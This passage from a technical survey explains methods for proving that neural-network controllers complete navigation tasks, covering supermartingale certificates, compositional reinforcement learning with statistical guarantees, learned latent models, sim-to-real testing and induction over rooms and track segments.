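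Suppose L_V is 5, L_f is 1 and L_π is 3, which makes K equal to 25. If V falls by slightly more than 0.05 at every grid point, a mesh of 0.002 is fine enough. This mesh has 1,500 points along each side of the floor, or 2.25 million in all. Halving K would allow a mesh twice as coarse, with a quarter of the points, so the learner also penalises steep networks. But a high λ requires a steep V, so a better guarantee requires a finer mesh.

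The verifier can't compute the expected value exactly for a neural network, so it splits the range of the noise into intervals, bounds V for each interval, and weights the bounds by the intervals' probabilities. If any check fails, it refines the grid for the next round.

The 2022 paper tested this on three tasks without rooms, with a three-hour limit. It proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a system with two state variables, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. The method did worse at checking fixed controllers, and found no certificate for any of the three tasks when given briefly trained ones. When it could also adjust the controller, it proved 96.7% for the first task and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

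These checks need the noise distribution and a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects that neural certificates and related methods, as a class, either rely on an accurate or fully known model or do not scale to large problems.

### The Stochastic Nine Rooms experiment

Stochastic Nine Rooms is a single trip to the top-right room under random noise. The verifier timed out without a proof for a single controller covering the whole trip, so Žikelić and colleagues used SpectRL to split the trip into legs and allowed up to four hours for each. The table lists the nine legs for which the verifier found a proof, with rooms numbered from 1 as in the endless task.

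| From room | To room | Proved probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (2,1) | 75.1% |
| (1,1) | (3,1) | 57.7% |
| (1,1) | (1,2) | 72.3% |
| (2,1) | (3,1) | 71.4% |
| (1,2) | (3,2) | 61.5% |
| (1,2) | (2,2) | 72.2% |
| (2,2) | (2,3) | 73.3% |
| (2,3) | (3,2) | 68.5% |
| (3,2) | (3,3) | 74.5% |

The two lowest values belong to legs that pass straight through one room to the next. CLAPS failed to prove other legs. The simplest route goes through the bottom-right room (3,1), and CLAPS proved two legs into that room but none out of it.

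The best verified path is (1,1) → (1,2) → (3,2) → (3,3). Its bound is the product 0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745, or 33.1%, which the paper gives as 33.0%. Multiplying is valid even if the legs aren't independent, because each bound holds from every position in the leg's entry set, whatever happened before. In the runs the paper plots, the three controllers never touch a wall, so the bound is probably low more because the certificates are conservative than because the controllers fail.

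Only one of these legs, (3,2) → (3,3), belongs to Wang and Zhu's endless lap. If all four legs of that lap had the same bound of 74.5%, the guaranteed chance of success would be 31% for one lap and below 1% for four laps.

### What repetition does to the bound

Even a much better bound shrinks quickly as laps repeat. If each leg succeeds with probability at least 99.9%, a lap of four legs succeeds with probability at least 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. Each further lap multiplies the bound by the same factor, so it halves about every 173 laps.

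| Proved per leg | One lap | 1,000 laps | Laps until the guarantee halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% | below 10^−17 | 17 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 1.8% | 173 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9996% | 99.6% | 173,000 |

A controller that never fails can have a certificate that proves only a 99.9% chance of success on each leg. The bound for the whole task then tends to zero as the number of legs grows, while the true chance stays at one.

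The true chance of completing n laps does tend to zero as n grows if there is a fixed number c above zero such that, wherever in the entry set a lap starts, the agent fails during that lap with probability at least c. The chance is then at most (1 − c)^n. Orey's theorem, a classical result that Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) use in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, implies that the chance still tends to zero under a weaker condition, that from every possible start of a lap the agent fails at some later time with probability at least c.

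Some risk on every lap doesn't by itself make eventual failure certain. If the risk is 1/4 on the first lap, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, half of all runs succeed forever. Such a pattern is unlikely in 9Rooms, because every lap starts in the same bounded region with the same controllers. If the risk varies continuously over that region, including its edges, it has a minimum there. If that minimum is above zero, the true chance of succeeding forever is zero. If the minimum is zero, some starting positions carry no risk for the coming lap.

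Normally distributed noise always falls under the second case. From any position on the floor, a single noise sample can push the agent into a wall. Because the floor is bounded, the probability of this has a positive lower bound, so every controller eventually crashes with probability one. A useful guarantee that the agent can circle forever therefore requires bounded noise, or at least noise that can't push the agent into a wall from anywhere it travels.

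### Claims that stay meaningful

An engineer who can't rule out failure can still prove a lower bound on the probability of completing a fixed number of laps. If each leg succeeds with probability at least 99.9%, the agent completes 26 laps with probability at least 90%, but only two with probability at least 99%. To complete 1,000 laps with probability at least 99%, each leg may fail with probability at most about 2.5 in a million, and the simple bound then requires a λ of about 400,000. V would have to rise to that value within 0.35 units, which requires a slope of over a million. In the entry region, V is at most 1 and can't fall by more than 1 in a step, so the margin τ · K has to be below 1. A uniform grid would need more than ten trillion points to satisfy this. Mesh-checked certificates with a single Lipschitz constant are therefore practical only for a small number of laps.

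Other methods fix the number of steps in advance. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies neural networks that choose their actions probabilistically. The method groups states into polyhedra and computes a range for the probability of each action in each group. From these ranges it derives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. For a room task, k would have to be at least 32 per lap.

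The average number of laps before a failure also remains informative. If every lap succeeds with probability at least p wherever it starts, the agent completes at least p/(1 − p) laps on average, which is 249 laps when each leg succeeds with probability 99.9%. Individual runs can fail much earlier than this average. If the risk stays constant at this level, about 22% of runs fail within the first 62 laps.

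The strongest claim is that the agent succeeds forever with probability one, and repeating the task doesn't weaken it. This claim can also be combined with a probability bound, so if the agent reaches the lap with probability at least 99%, and every run succeeds from there, it circles forever with probability at least 99%. For 9Rooms, an engineer could prove the two legs before the lap with supermartingales and the lap itself with VEL-∞, provided the second leg ends inside the lap's entry set.

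### Certificates for endless tasks

Henzinger and colleagues published one of the first supermartingale certificates that prove a bound on the probability of success for endless tasks in general. Their two-part certificate assigns values to pairs of a position and an automaton state.

The safety function bounds the chance that the run ever leaves a safe set. It starts at or below a negative number η and is at least zero wherever the task has become impossible. At each step it falls by at least ε in expectation, and its possible changes lie within a range of width M. The probability that it ever reaches zero is then at most exp(8 · η · ε / M²). The liveness function is never negative and falls in expectation until the automaton accepts, when it may rise by a limited amount. A run that stays in the safe set therefore reaches an accepting state again and again.

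For the random walk that normally keeps returning below zero, the certificate has η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1. The bound on the probability of failure is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. All eleven tests used one-dimensional random walks like this one, and each produced a 99.99% guarantee of success in under a second to about three minutes.

None of the tests involved rooms, and the safety function has to meet a condition that it can't meet there. Its expected value must fall by ε at every step while the run stays in the safe set. On an infinite line the function can keep falling forever, since the walk drifts towards minus infinity. But the method searches for polynomials, and a polynomial has a lowest value on a bounded floor. If its expected value kept falling, every run would eventually have to leave the safe set, which contradicts the guarantee. An agent circling in 9Rooms therefore can't have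 such a certificate, however good its controller is. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate may not exist even when the controller meets the specification.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends certificates that prove a property holds with probability one, so that they also give upper and lower bounds on the probability that it holds. Its program searches for polynomial certificates and controllers together, and its examples have infinitely many states.

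Abate and Ichtchenko proved that if a system with countably many states satisfies an endless task with probability one, a certificate of their kind exists. For lower probabilities, certificates exist that give bounds as close to the true probability as desired. The proof splits the task into reaching a region that the system never leaves and succeeding there with probability one. Such regions play the role that good bottom components play on a finite grid. The split also works in a continuous room, which has uncountably many positions, but the guarantee that a certificate exists does not carry over.

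The closest test to a room task is in Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. They build a certificate from the value function of reinforcement learning, which is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every visit to A and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. The total can't exceed 100, and 100 minus the value function is a certificate that the agent keeps returning to A forever. If each lap takes exactly 20 steps, this certificate is 94.5 at A, rises to 95.5 one step later, and then falls by at least 0.045 at each step until the next visit. With random slips, the same holds in expectation, provided the average time to the next visit has an upper limit.

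They tested the idea on a maze of 20 × 20 cells with walls between some of them. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6, and an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. One of the eight tasks was to visit regions a and b infinitely often without ever entering a hole. For each task, they compared a good controller, which succeeds with probability one, with a bad one, which doesn't. The certificate conditions held for all eight good controllers and failed for all eight bad ones, and the model checker PRISM confirmed the classification. On the task with two regions, the bad controller succeeded with probability 0.83.

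On a maze this small, PRISM can settle the question without a certificate. The test also relied on exact value functions, computed by solving linear equations. In a continuous room, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and a verifier would have to check the result over the whole floor. Abate and colleagues leave that experiment to future work and note that no method yet exists for learning certificates of this general kind from data.

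## Working with rooms whose dynamics are unknown

The proofs for continuous rooms in the earlier sections need a formula for how the agent moves, but often there is none. The rooms may exist only in a physics engine or a video game, or they may be real rooms where an engineer can only record what the robot does. Counting successes and failures can then support a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which gives an error bound and a confidence level. For example, a controller might be guaranteed to fail in at most 1% of runs, with 99% confidence. The 1% short of full confidence allows for an unlucky sample.

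### A required success probability for each controller

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, divide a trip through a labyrinth among controllers that each cover a short stretch. In 2023 Neary and colleagues extended the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Each controller has

- an entry set, the states in which it may start,
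- an exit set, the states in which it has finished,
- a time limit,
- a required probability p of reaching the exit set in time, which must hold from every state in the entry set.

Each controller's exit set must also lie entirely inside any other controller's entry set that it overlaps.

A small high-level model then represents the whole labyrinth. Its states are the regions where one controller hands over to the next, plus a goal state and a failure state. Choosing a controller leads to its exit region with probability p and to the failure state with probability 1 − p. By the composition theorem, if every controller meets its requirement, the agent reaches the goal in the labyrinth with at least the probability computed in the small model.

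Multiplying the probabilities along a route is valid because each one holds from every state in the controller's entry set, as with the proved bounds for Stochastic Nine Rooms. The theorem covers only a single trip.

### Revising requirements that a controller can't meet

The engineer sets only the overall requirement, which is 95% for the labyrinth. A program works out the rest by looking for the smallest sum of the individual probabilities that still lets some route reach the goal with probability 0.95. Controllers that the route doesn't need get a requirement of zero. The program then repeats these steps:

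1. It solves the optimisation problem to get a requirement for each controller.
2. It picks the controller furthest below its requirement and trains it for 50,000 steps.
3. It runs that controller 300 times and estimates its success rate.
4. It adds the estimate to the problem as a lower limit on the requirement, since the controller already achieves this much. Once the controller has used up its training budget, the estimate becomes an upper limit as well.
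5. It computes the best route from the current estimates and stops if that route reaches 0.95.

If no solution satisfies the limits, the program reports that the task is infeasible. The engineer can then accept a lower probability, allow more training, or divide the task into shorter stretches.

### The labyrinth experiments

The labyrinth has a short route through rooms with lava and a longer one that avoids them. On the grid version, the program first chose the short route, which needs four controllers, and required a success probability of about 0.97 from two of them and almost 1 from the other two. Because of the random slips, the controller for the upper lava room never got above 0.88, so no route through that room could reach the required 0.95 overall. When this controller's budget of 500,000 steps ran out, the program switched to the longer route. It then required 0.99 from each of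 five other controllers, which is just enough because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951.

The program made the same switch when the agent saw only a small image of its surroundings. This time the lava controller reached 0.94, but the predicted success rate for the whole trip was 0.91, still four percentage points below the target.

Training in parts also took fewer steps. On the grid, the five-controller solution needed fewer than two million training steps, while a single network for the whole trip needed about 30 million. In the version with a rolling ball, the divided task took 450,000 steps, while a single network still failed after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the single network had no information about where one stretch ends and the next begins.

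On the grid, the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones. But the 300 runs have other weaknesses as evidence for a guarantee, besides the gap between average and worst entry states. If the true success rate is 0.97, the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The program also stops as soon as the estimates are high enough, which favours estimates that are high by chance.

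Retesting the finished controllers on fresh runs would fix the second problem. If a controller succeeds in 459 independent runs out of 459, its failure rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. With five controllers, the chances of error add up to at most 5%. The engineer could then claim 95% success for the trip with 95% confidence, provided each test covers the worst entry state. On the grid, the entry sets are finite lists, so the engineer can test every entry state separately. The test is strict, however, and a controller that fails only once in 1,000 runs would pass it about 63% of the time.

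### Reusing controllers in new labyrinths

For the transfer experiment, Neary and colleagues arranged six different rooms into four labyrinths. The agent again rolled a ball and had to reach the goal with probability 0.95. Each controller observed its position relative to the entrance of its own stretch, so its input did not depend on where the room was placed.

In the first labyrinth, the program trained three controllers in 150,000 steps. In each of the next two, it reused two existing controllers and trained one more. Before the agent had taken a step in the fourth, the program found a route that used only existing controllers and predicted that the requirement would hold.

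The prediction depends on the accuracy of the old estimates and assumes that a room behaves the same in its new place. If a copied room had a more slippery floor, the small model would still contain the old probabilities. It is a separate question whether a proof can cover new layouts in general and any number of rooms.

### Learning a small model of each room

Success counts don't show what happens inside a room. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) also learn a model of the dynamics inside a room. This latent model has finitely many states, and an encoder φ maps every real state s to one of them. The controller chooses actions based on the latent state alone, so a program can compute exactly how well the controller performs in the latent model.

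The idea began as a form of distillation. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) distilled a trained network into a latent model and a controller for that model by making recorded runs as likely as possible under the model. This kind of training tends to collapse, so that the encoder assigns every real state to the same latent state. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) instead minimised how much the model's runs would have to change to match the recorded ones. This made distillation up to ten times faster, and the resulting models were used to check properties about the time until failure. The 2025 method trains the latent model and the controller in alternation, without a separate distillation step.

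The transition loss L measures how far the latent model is from reality. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state, which the encoder φ maps to a latent state. This gives a probability distribution over latent states. The latent model predicts this distribution from φ(s) and a. The distance between the true and predicted distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, if the model predicts that the agent gets through a doorway with probability 0.90 and otherwise stays put, and the true probability is 0.88, the distance is 0.02. L is the average distance over the states and actions that occur when the controller runs for a long time.

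The loss limits the error in the controller's value. The value V(s) is a discounted probability of success, in which reaching the target after t steps counts γ^t instead of 1. If V̄ is the value in the latent model, then

average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ).

The bound holds because the real room and the model reach different latent states with probability L on average at each step, when their outcomes are paired to agree as often as possible. Each difference changes the value by at most 1, and discounting reduces its effect. The total change is therefore at most γL + γ²L + γ³L + …, which sums to the bound, γL/(1 − γ).

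With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times the loss. A loss of 0.001 therefore gives a bound of 0.099, and a loss above about 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

The bound is also an average over the states that the agent visits. For the value at the start of a run, Delgrange and colleagues prove a weaker bound, L/(1 − γ) times the average length of a training run. If training runs last 100 steps on average, a loss of 0.001 allows an error of 10, and lowering the bound to 0.1 requires a loss of 0.00001.

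### How many samples the bound takes

L depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the program estimates it by running the controller. After each step, the program looks up the probability that the latent model assigned to the latent state that came next. The estimate is one minus the average of these probabilities.

About 15,000 independent samples are enough to bound the loss with a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. But the value bound multiplies this margin by 99. To keep the margin on the value at 0.01, the margin on the loss has to be about 0.0001, and a margin 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples. The sampling theorem gives the number of steps T for a margin ε and a confidence of 1 − δ:

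T ≥ γ² · ln(1/δ) / (2 · ε² · (1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 147 million steps. An earlier version of the work, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), has no factor γ² in the formula and arrives at 150 million. The bound for the start of a run requires far more, about 1.8 trillion steps for training runs of 100 steps and an estimated loss of 0.00001.

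The estimate also counts randomness as error. Suppose an obstacle moves left or right with equal probability and the latent model predicts exactly that. Whichever way the obstacle moves, the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimated loss is 0.5 although the true loss is zero. The estimate is still a valid upper bound, but it can be small only where almost nothing is random.

In the experiments, the loss bounds ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 for a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 for rooms in the video game Doom. Even the smallest loss bound gives an error bound of more than 31, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these controllers. The latent models weren't necessarily poor, though, since both environments contain randomly moving opponents.

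### A planner that picks a controller for each room

In the 2025 method, the engineer supplies a map of which rooms connect. The program trains controllers that steer the agent out of a room in a given direction without hitting anything. When the agent enters a room, a planner chooses the exit, which determines the controller to use.

The planner has to remember which door the agent entered by, because an exit that is safe to reach from one door may lie behind a trap when the agent enters by another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that an optimal planner needs no other memory.

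They then reduce the planning problem to a small model with one state for each way of entering a room, plus a failure state. For a three-by-three map with doors between all neighbouring rooms, that is 25 states, however complicated the rooms are inside. The model uses each controller's discounted value as the probability of reaching the next room. This works because discounts multiply. If the agent crosses two rooms in three steps each, the product γ³ · γ³ is γ⁶, the correct discount for six steps.

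During training the agent started at random positions, but under the planner it always enters through a door, so it may spend its time in different parts of the room. A further theorem shows that the guarantees carry over if training covered every state the agent visits under the planner. The program also has to learn where the agent enters each room, which adds another loss. The theorem proves that the resulting bound holds for some constant but doesn't give its value. The predictions become exact as the losses go to zero, but an engineer can't calculate the error for a given loss without knowing the constant.

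### Predicted and observed success

Delgrange and colleagues trained four controllers for each environment, one per direction, and used them in every room. They then added rooms and opponents to the grid world, and opponents to the Doom map, without retraining the controllers. In the grid world, the agent can survive a set number of hits, listed here as lives.

| Environment | Rooms | Opponents | Lives | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
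|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The values in the last two columns are discounted, so they are much lower than the success rates. In the first Doom test, for instance, a success rate of 89% and a value of 0.234 imply that successful runs took at least 133 steps on average.

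The Doom predictions are good. Two are within about 3% of the observed value, and the third is 26% too high. The grid predictions are too high by factors of 1.8 to 760. The paper calls them consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed discounted value and the success rate. But each prediction is itself a discounted value, so it should match the observed discounted value.

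The controllers were still useful. An ordinary deep Q-network, trained on the whole nine-room grid with extra rewards to guide it, struggled to learn the task at all.

### What discounting leaves unproved

These values apply to a single trip that ends at the target, so they do not cover a second lap. An engineer could define a discounted value for repeated laps, but late failures would barely affect it, as with Wang and Zhu's discounted count of goal visits. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 1,000 steps, or about 31 laps of 32 steps, has a weight of only 0.00004.

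Moving γ closer to 1 gives later steps more weight but weakens the bound. Covering roughly 1,000 laps would require 1/(1 − γ) to be about 32,000. To keep the error within 0.1, the loss could then be at most 0.000003, and the sampling theorem would require about 15 trillion steps for a margin of 0.01.

When the agent must run an unlimited number of laps, no loss above zero is small enough to guarantee that the latent model predicts the probability of success accurately. Suppose the agent hits a wall with probability one in a billion on every lap, and the latent model leaves this transition out. The loss is tiny, and the discounted values in the latent model are almost identical to the true ones. But the latent model predicts that the agent will succeed forever with probability one, when the true probability is zero.

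### Treating model error as extra noise

To guarantee that every run succeeds, the engineer instead models the dynamics with an approximate formula and proves that the controller completes the task under a wider noise limit. If the formula's prediction is never off by more than e in one step, the real agent behaves like the modelled one with up to e of additional noise.

The single-leg example shows how much model error this allows. The half-width of the agent's possible positions there settles at twice the largest disturbance per step, and the target has a half-width of 0.1, so the proof holds for disturbances of up to 0.05. Noise accounts for 0.02 of this, which leaves 0.03 for model error. If the motor is 10% weaker than the model assumes, an action moves the agent 0.09 times its value instead of 0.1 times. Actions are at most 1, so the model error is at most 0.01, and the half-width settles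 at 0.06. In 9Rooms, where the noise limit is only 0.005, the same weak motor would triple the largest disturbance, and the original proof would no longer apply.

The hard part is finding e. An engineer can record many steps and compare them with the model's predictions, but the largest recorded error may not be the largest possible. Covering the gaps requires a limit on how quickly the error changes, and this limit is usually an assumption. Suppose the recorded errors are at most 0.01, and every combination of position and action is within 0.01 of a recorded one along each axis. If the error can change by at most 0.01 over that distance, then e is at most 0.02. For the whole floor of 9Rooms and all actions, this would take about 225 million recordings. Recording only near the path that the agent will follow would take far fewer. With noise, each recording mixes model error with a random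 push, so any bound on e holds only with a certain confidence.

Wang and Zhu's 2024 method computes reachable sets over a learned model, and Wu et al. proved safety for dynamics given by a neural network. A proof about a learned model covers the real system only if the verifier has allowed for the difference between the two.

### Checking the noise limit at run time

A program can check the assumed noise limit while the agent is moving. In 9Rooms it subtracts the modelled movement from the actual one,

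w(t) = s(t+1) − s(t) − 0.1 · min(max(a(t), −1), 1),

and compares the result along each axis with 0.005. If the noise is triangular but its true limit is 0.006, a violation shows up about once in 18 steps, well within the first lap. If the true limit is 0.0051, it takes about 1,300 steps, or 40 laps, on average. Sensor errors blur the check. If each position reading can be off by 0.001, the calculated noise can be off by 0.002, so a result between 0.003 and 0.007 leaves the question open.

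If the noise exceeds the assumed limit but the agent is still inside the set that the verifier computed for that step, the proof covers the rest of the run as long as later noise stays within the limit. Wide sets therefore make the system more robust. In the single-leg example, suppose the engineer uses a band with a half-width of 0.1 around the moving reference point and the doorway is wide enough for it. From anywhere in the band, the agent can take a single push of 0.05, two and a half times the assumed limit, and still be inside the band after the step.

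If the push carries the agent out of the band, the program needs a backup, such as a controller proven to return the agent to the centre of the room from a larger region. A large enough push can still drive the agent into a wall in one step, before the monitor can respond.

Latent models have a similar problem, because the loss is averaged over the states that the controller previously visited. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that was trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data does not include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and marking the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence. The paper is a research agenda and has no experiments.

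### From simulation to a robot

Many engineers train controllers in simulation and then move them to a robot. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, add a statistical test to the training:

1. They start with a small region of states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable under a linear model.
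2. They train a network on selected starting states from this region and on random disturbances.
3. They test the network on fresh simulated runs. If any run fails, they add it to the training set and train again.
4. If no run fails, they enlarge the region along one axis and repeat the process until no axis can grow any further.

If a network passes, we can be 99% confident that it violates the safety limits or misses its performance target in at most 1% of runs. Observing 459 runs without a failure would support the same conclusion.

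For a cart with a pole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the starting region, and for a drone it was 224 times as large. The cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so if both figures are ratios of volumes, each axis grew by about 57% on average in both cases. Four versions of a standard reinforcement learning method, trained for comparison, all failed the test. They violated the safety limits in 3% to 20% of runs with the cart and in 5% to 54% with the drone.

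The stated confidence applies to a single test, but the procedure tests many networks and keeps those that pass. If it tested 50 networks that each failed in slightly more than 1% of runs, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 39%. One more test of the finished network on new runs would solve this.

On a real drone, with a powerful fan blowing, the linear controller failed and both of the new networks completed the course. The network trained with random errors in its observations and actions flew more smoothly and closer to the planned path than the other.

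However, passing the test in one simulator did not ensure success elsewhere. Curcio and colleagues also tried the networks from the first round, which had passed for the smaller region. One of the two cart networks failed to stabilise the pole. Neither drone network completed its course in a second, more realistic simulator. The guarantee covers the starting states and disturbances that the first simulator generates, but the second simulator differed in ways the test had not sampled.

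*A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds this kind of second check to Neary and colleagues' method for a wheeled robot. The robot's controllers train in a simple simulator that runs faster than real time. A detailed simulator then tests how they interact with the robot's existing software before deployment. An engineer could also use the detailed simulator to re-estimate each controller's success probability and update the high-level model with the results.

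## Carrying a proof over to more rooms and new layouts

Closing a lap proves that an agent can circle through the same rooms forever, but the proof covers only that layout, not a building with one more room. A proof for corridors of any length must cover infinitely many layouts, though the run through each one is finite. A verifier that checked corridors with one room, two rooms, three rooms and so on would never finish.

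### Induction over rooms

Induction replaces the list with a single check. The engineer measures the agent's position from the centre of the current room and chooses one entry set for all rooms. Suppose the verifier proves that from every state in this set, the controller reaches the next room's entry set within H steps without touching a wall. The proof for each room then ends where the proof for the next one begins, so an agent that starts in the entry set of room 1 safely reaches the end of a corridor of N rooms within N · H steps, for any N.

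The controller from the single-leg example passes this check. If it starts within 0.1 units of a room's centre along each axis, then 20 steps later it is within about 0.04 units of the next room's centre. Crossing a corridor of 1,000 identical rooms takes 20,000 steps, but the verifier computes only 20 sets.

The controller must also receive the agent's position relative to the room. Training on the 9Rooms floor covers only coordinates between 0 and 3, and nobody has checked what the controller does at x = 57. The program that runs the controller therefore has to subtract the position of the room's centre from the agent's position before passing it to the controller.

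The same induction covers endless routes. If the agent ever hit a wall, it would do so in the nth room it entered, for some finite n, and the induction rules that out for every n. A proof that holds for every corridor therefore also covers any loop built from the same rooms, but a proof for one loop doesn't extend to every corridor because it covers only the rooms on that loop.

### One odd room

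Suppose room 500 has a cross-draught that can push the agent sideways by up to 0.06 units per step instead of 0.02. The sideways half-width of the agent's possible positions then settles at 0.12, so the agent may leave the room outside the next entry set. The induction stops there, so the proof doesn't cover any of the later rooms.

The agent may still work correctly. If it enters an ordinary room 0.12 units off centre, it returns to within 0.04 units of centre, so the engineer can repair the proof by widening every entry set to 0.12 units either side of centre and checking both kinds of room again. Draughty rooms can then appear anywhere in the corridor, provided the doorways are more than 0.24 units wide.

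A doorway in a different place is a worse problem. If each doorway is 0.3 units wide and the one out of room 500 is 0.3 units to the left of its usual place, the agent drives into the wall every time. Its safe passage through the first 499 rooms is no evidence that it can get through this one. The agent needs a second controller for rooms of this type and a way to recognise them. If each controller takes the agent from the common entry set back to that set, the induction works for any mixture of the two room types.

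### Race tracks built from five kinds of segment

Researchers have done this kind of proof for neural networks that control a small simulated race car. *Case Study* (2019), an early verification of such a car, assumed that every turn was a 90-degree right turn, which makes the track a square. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) allowed five kinds of hallway segment in any order: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right.

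They trained one network per kind of segment and gave each kind a pre-region, where the car may enter, and a post-region, where it finishes. The proof has two parts:

- **Within a segment:** from every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region within a bounded time and without a crash.
- **Between segments:** from every post-region, the car passes directly and safely into the pre-region of any segment that may follow. With five kinds there are 25 pairs to check.

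Together, these checks prove that the car completes every finite track built from the five kinds of segment. Ivanov and colleagues also found it much harder to train a single network for a whole example track.

The car doesn't know the layout and has to recognise each segment from a lidar scan, which can contain 1,081 distances. Another network, the mode predictor, chooses which controller to use. It can choose the wrong one, for example when the corner of a sharp turn is still out of range and the scan looks the same as in a straight hallway. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verify the predictor and the controllers as one system, so the proof includes the steps on which the wrong controller is in use.

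A program finds the regions by simulating the car and recording states that lead to a crash, along with pairs of states where the car gets from the first to the second. It then looks for boxes that exclude the crash states. If a box contains the first state of a pair, the matching box must contain the second. These boxes are only candidates, and the verifier still has to prove that they work.

In the model, a scan depends only on the current segment and the car's position in it. On a real track, the beams may reach into the next segment, and the proof applies only where this doesn't change the scan.

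*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* extends the idea to cars that succeed only with some probability. For each kind of segment, it computes the probability of an error from each starting state and the probabilities of the states where the car otherwise ends up. To join two segments, a program adds the error probability of the first to that of the second, weighted by the probability of each state in which the car arrives. "Acceleration rules" then bound the error probability for segments in any order, without fixing their number in advance.

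As with laps, the guarantee weakens with every segment. An error probability of up to 0.1% per segment allows up to a 63% chance of at least one error over 1,000 segments. The probabilities are also estimates from recorded sensor data, and they can differ greatly between conditions that look alike on a map. In the paper's other case study, a network that guides aircraft along taxiways estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A taxiway at night is like a room that differs from the others, and the paper summarizes it separately.

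### Controllers built to repeat

Ivanov and colleagues chose the segments by hand, but some learning methods are designed to find the repeating part of a task automatically. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning controllers in the form of state machines. A state machine has a few modes, each with a simple rule for choosing the action, and conditions for switching between them.

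In their main example, a car has to leave a tight parking space:

- In mode 1, it drives forward and to the left until the car in front is at most 0.31 m away, then switches to mode 2.
- In mode 2, it drives backward and to the right until the car behind is at most 0.33 m away, then switches back to mode 1.
- Once it is far enough out of the space, it switches from mode 1 to mode 3, which straightens it in the lane.

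A tighter space takes more back-and-forth moves, but the state machine stays the same, because nothing in it fixes their number.

Optimising a state machine directly tends to fail, since small changes to a switching condition can have abrupt effects. Inala and colleagues instead use a teacher that adapts to its student:

1. For each of several starting positions, the teacher computes a plan without loops, which is a list of actions and how long to apply each one. This uses an accurate model of the car and is a comparatively easy problem.
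2. The student fits a state machine to the plans. It estimates which mode each part of a plan belongs to, then adjusts the actions and switching conditions to match, and repeats both steps.
3. The teacher computes new plans. This time it looks for plans that both score well and resemble what the student would do.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the student performs well.

An ordinary teacher might park in one space with three moves and in another with a long curve, and no small state machine could imitate both. The adapted teacher finds plans that share a pattern. In an example with two starting positions, the student's scores rose from −0.30 and −0.36 after one round to −0.15 and −0.04 after two, where 0 is the best possible score.

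Inala and colleagues then tested the controllers on harder or longer tasks than those used in training, with 1,000 runs for each. Four of the six tasks were:

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a parking space | 12–13.5 m between the other cars | 11–12 m | Every run succeeded |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 5 seconds, pole length 0.5 | 300 seconds, pole length 1.0 | Every run succeeded |
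| Flying a drone past obstacles | 40 m course | 80 m course | Some late collisions |
| Flying past regularly spaced obstacles that the drone can't sense | 60 m course | 120 m course | Some late collisions |

Ordinary neural networks mostly did well in training and poorly on the harder versions. But none of these results is a proof, even for the lengths tested. The drones collided only towards the end of the course, as you would expect if small errors build up from one obstacle to the next. An induction over obstacles would have to rule out this buildup by showing that the drone leaves each obstacle in a state from which it can pass the next.

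For an induction on the parking space, the engineer would also have to show that every forward-and-back pair of moves brings the car closer to the exit by at least some fixed amount, because the number of moves isn't known in advance. Otherwise the car could move safely back and forth between its neighbours forever.

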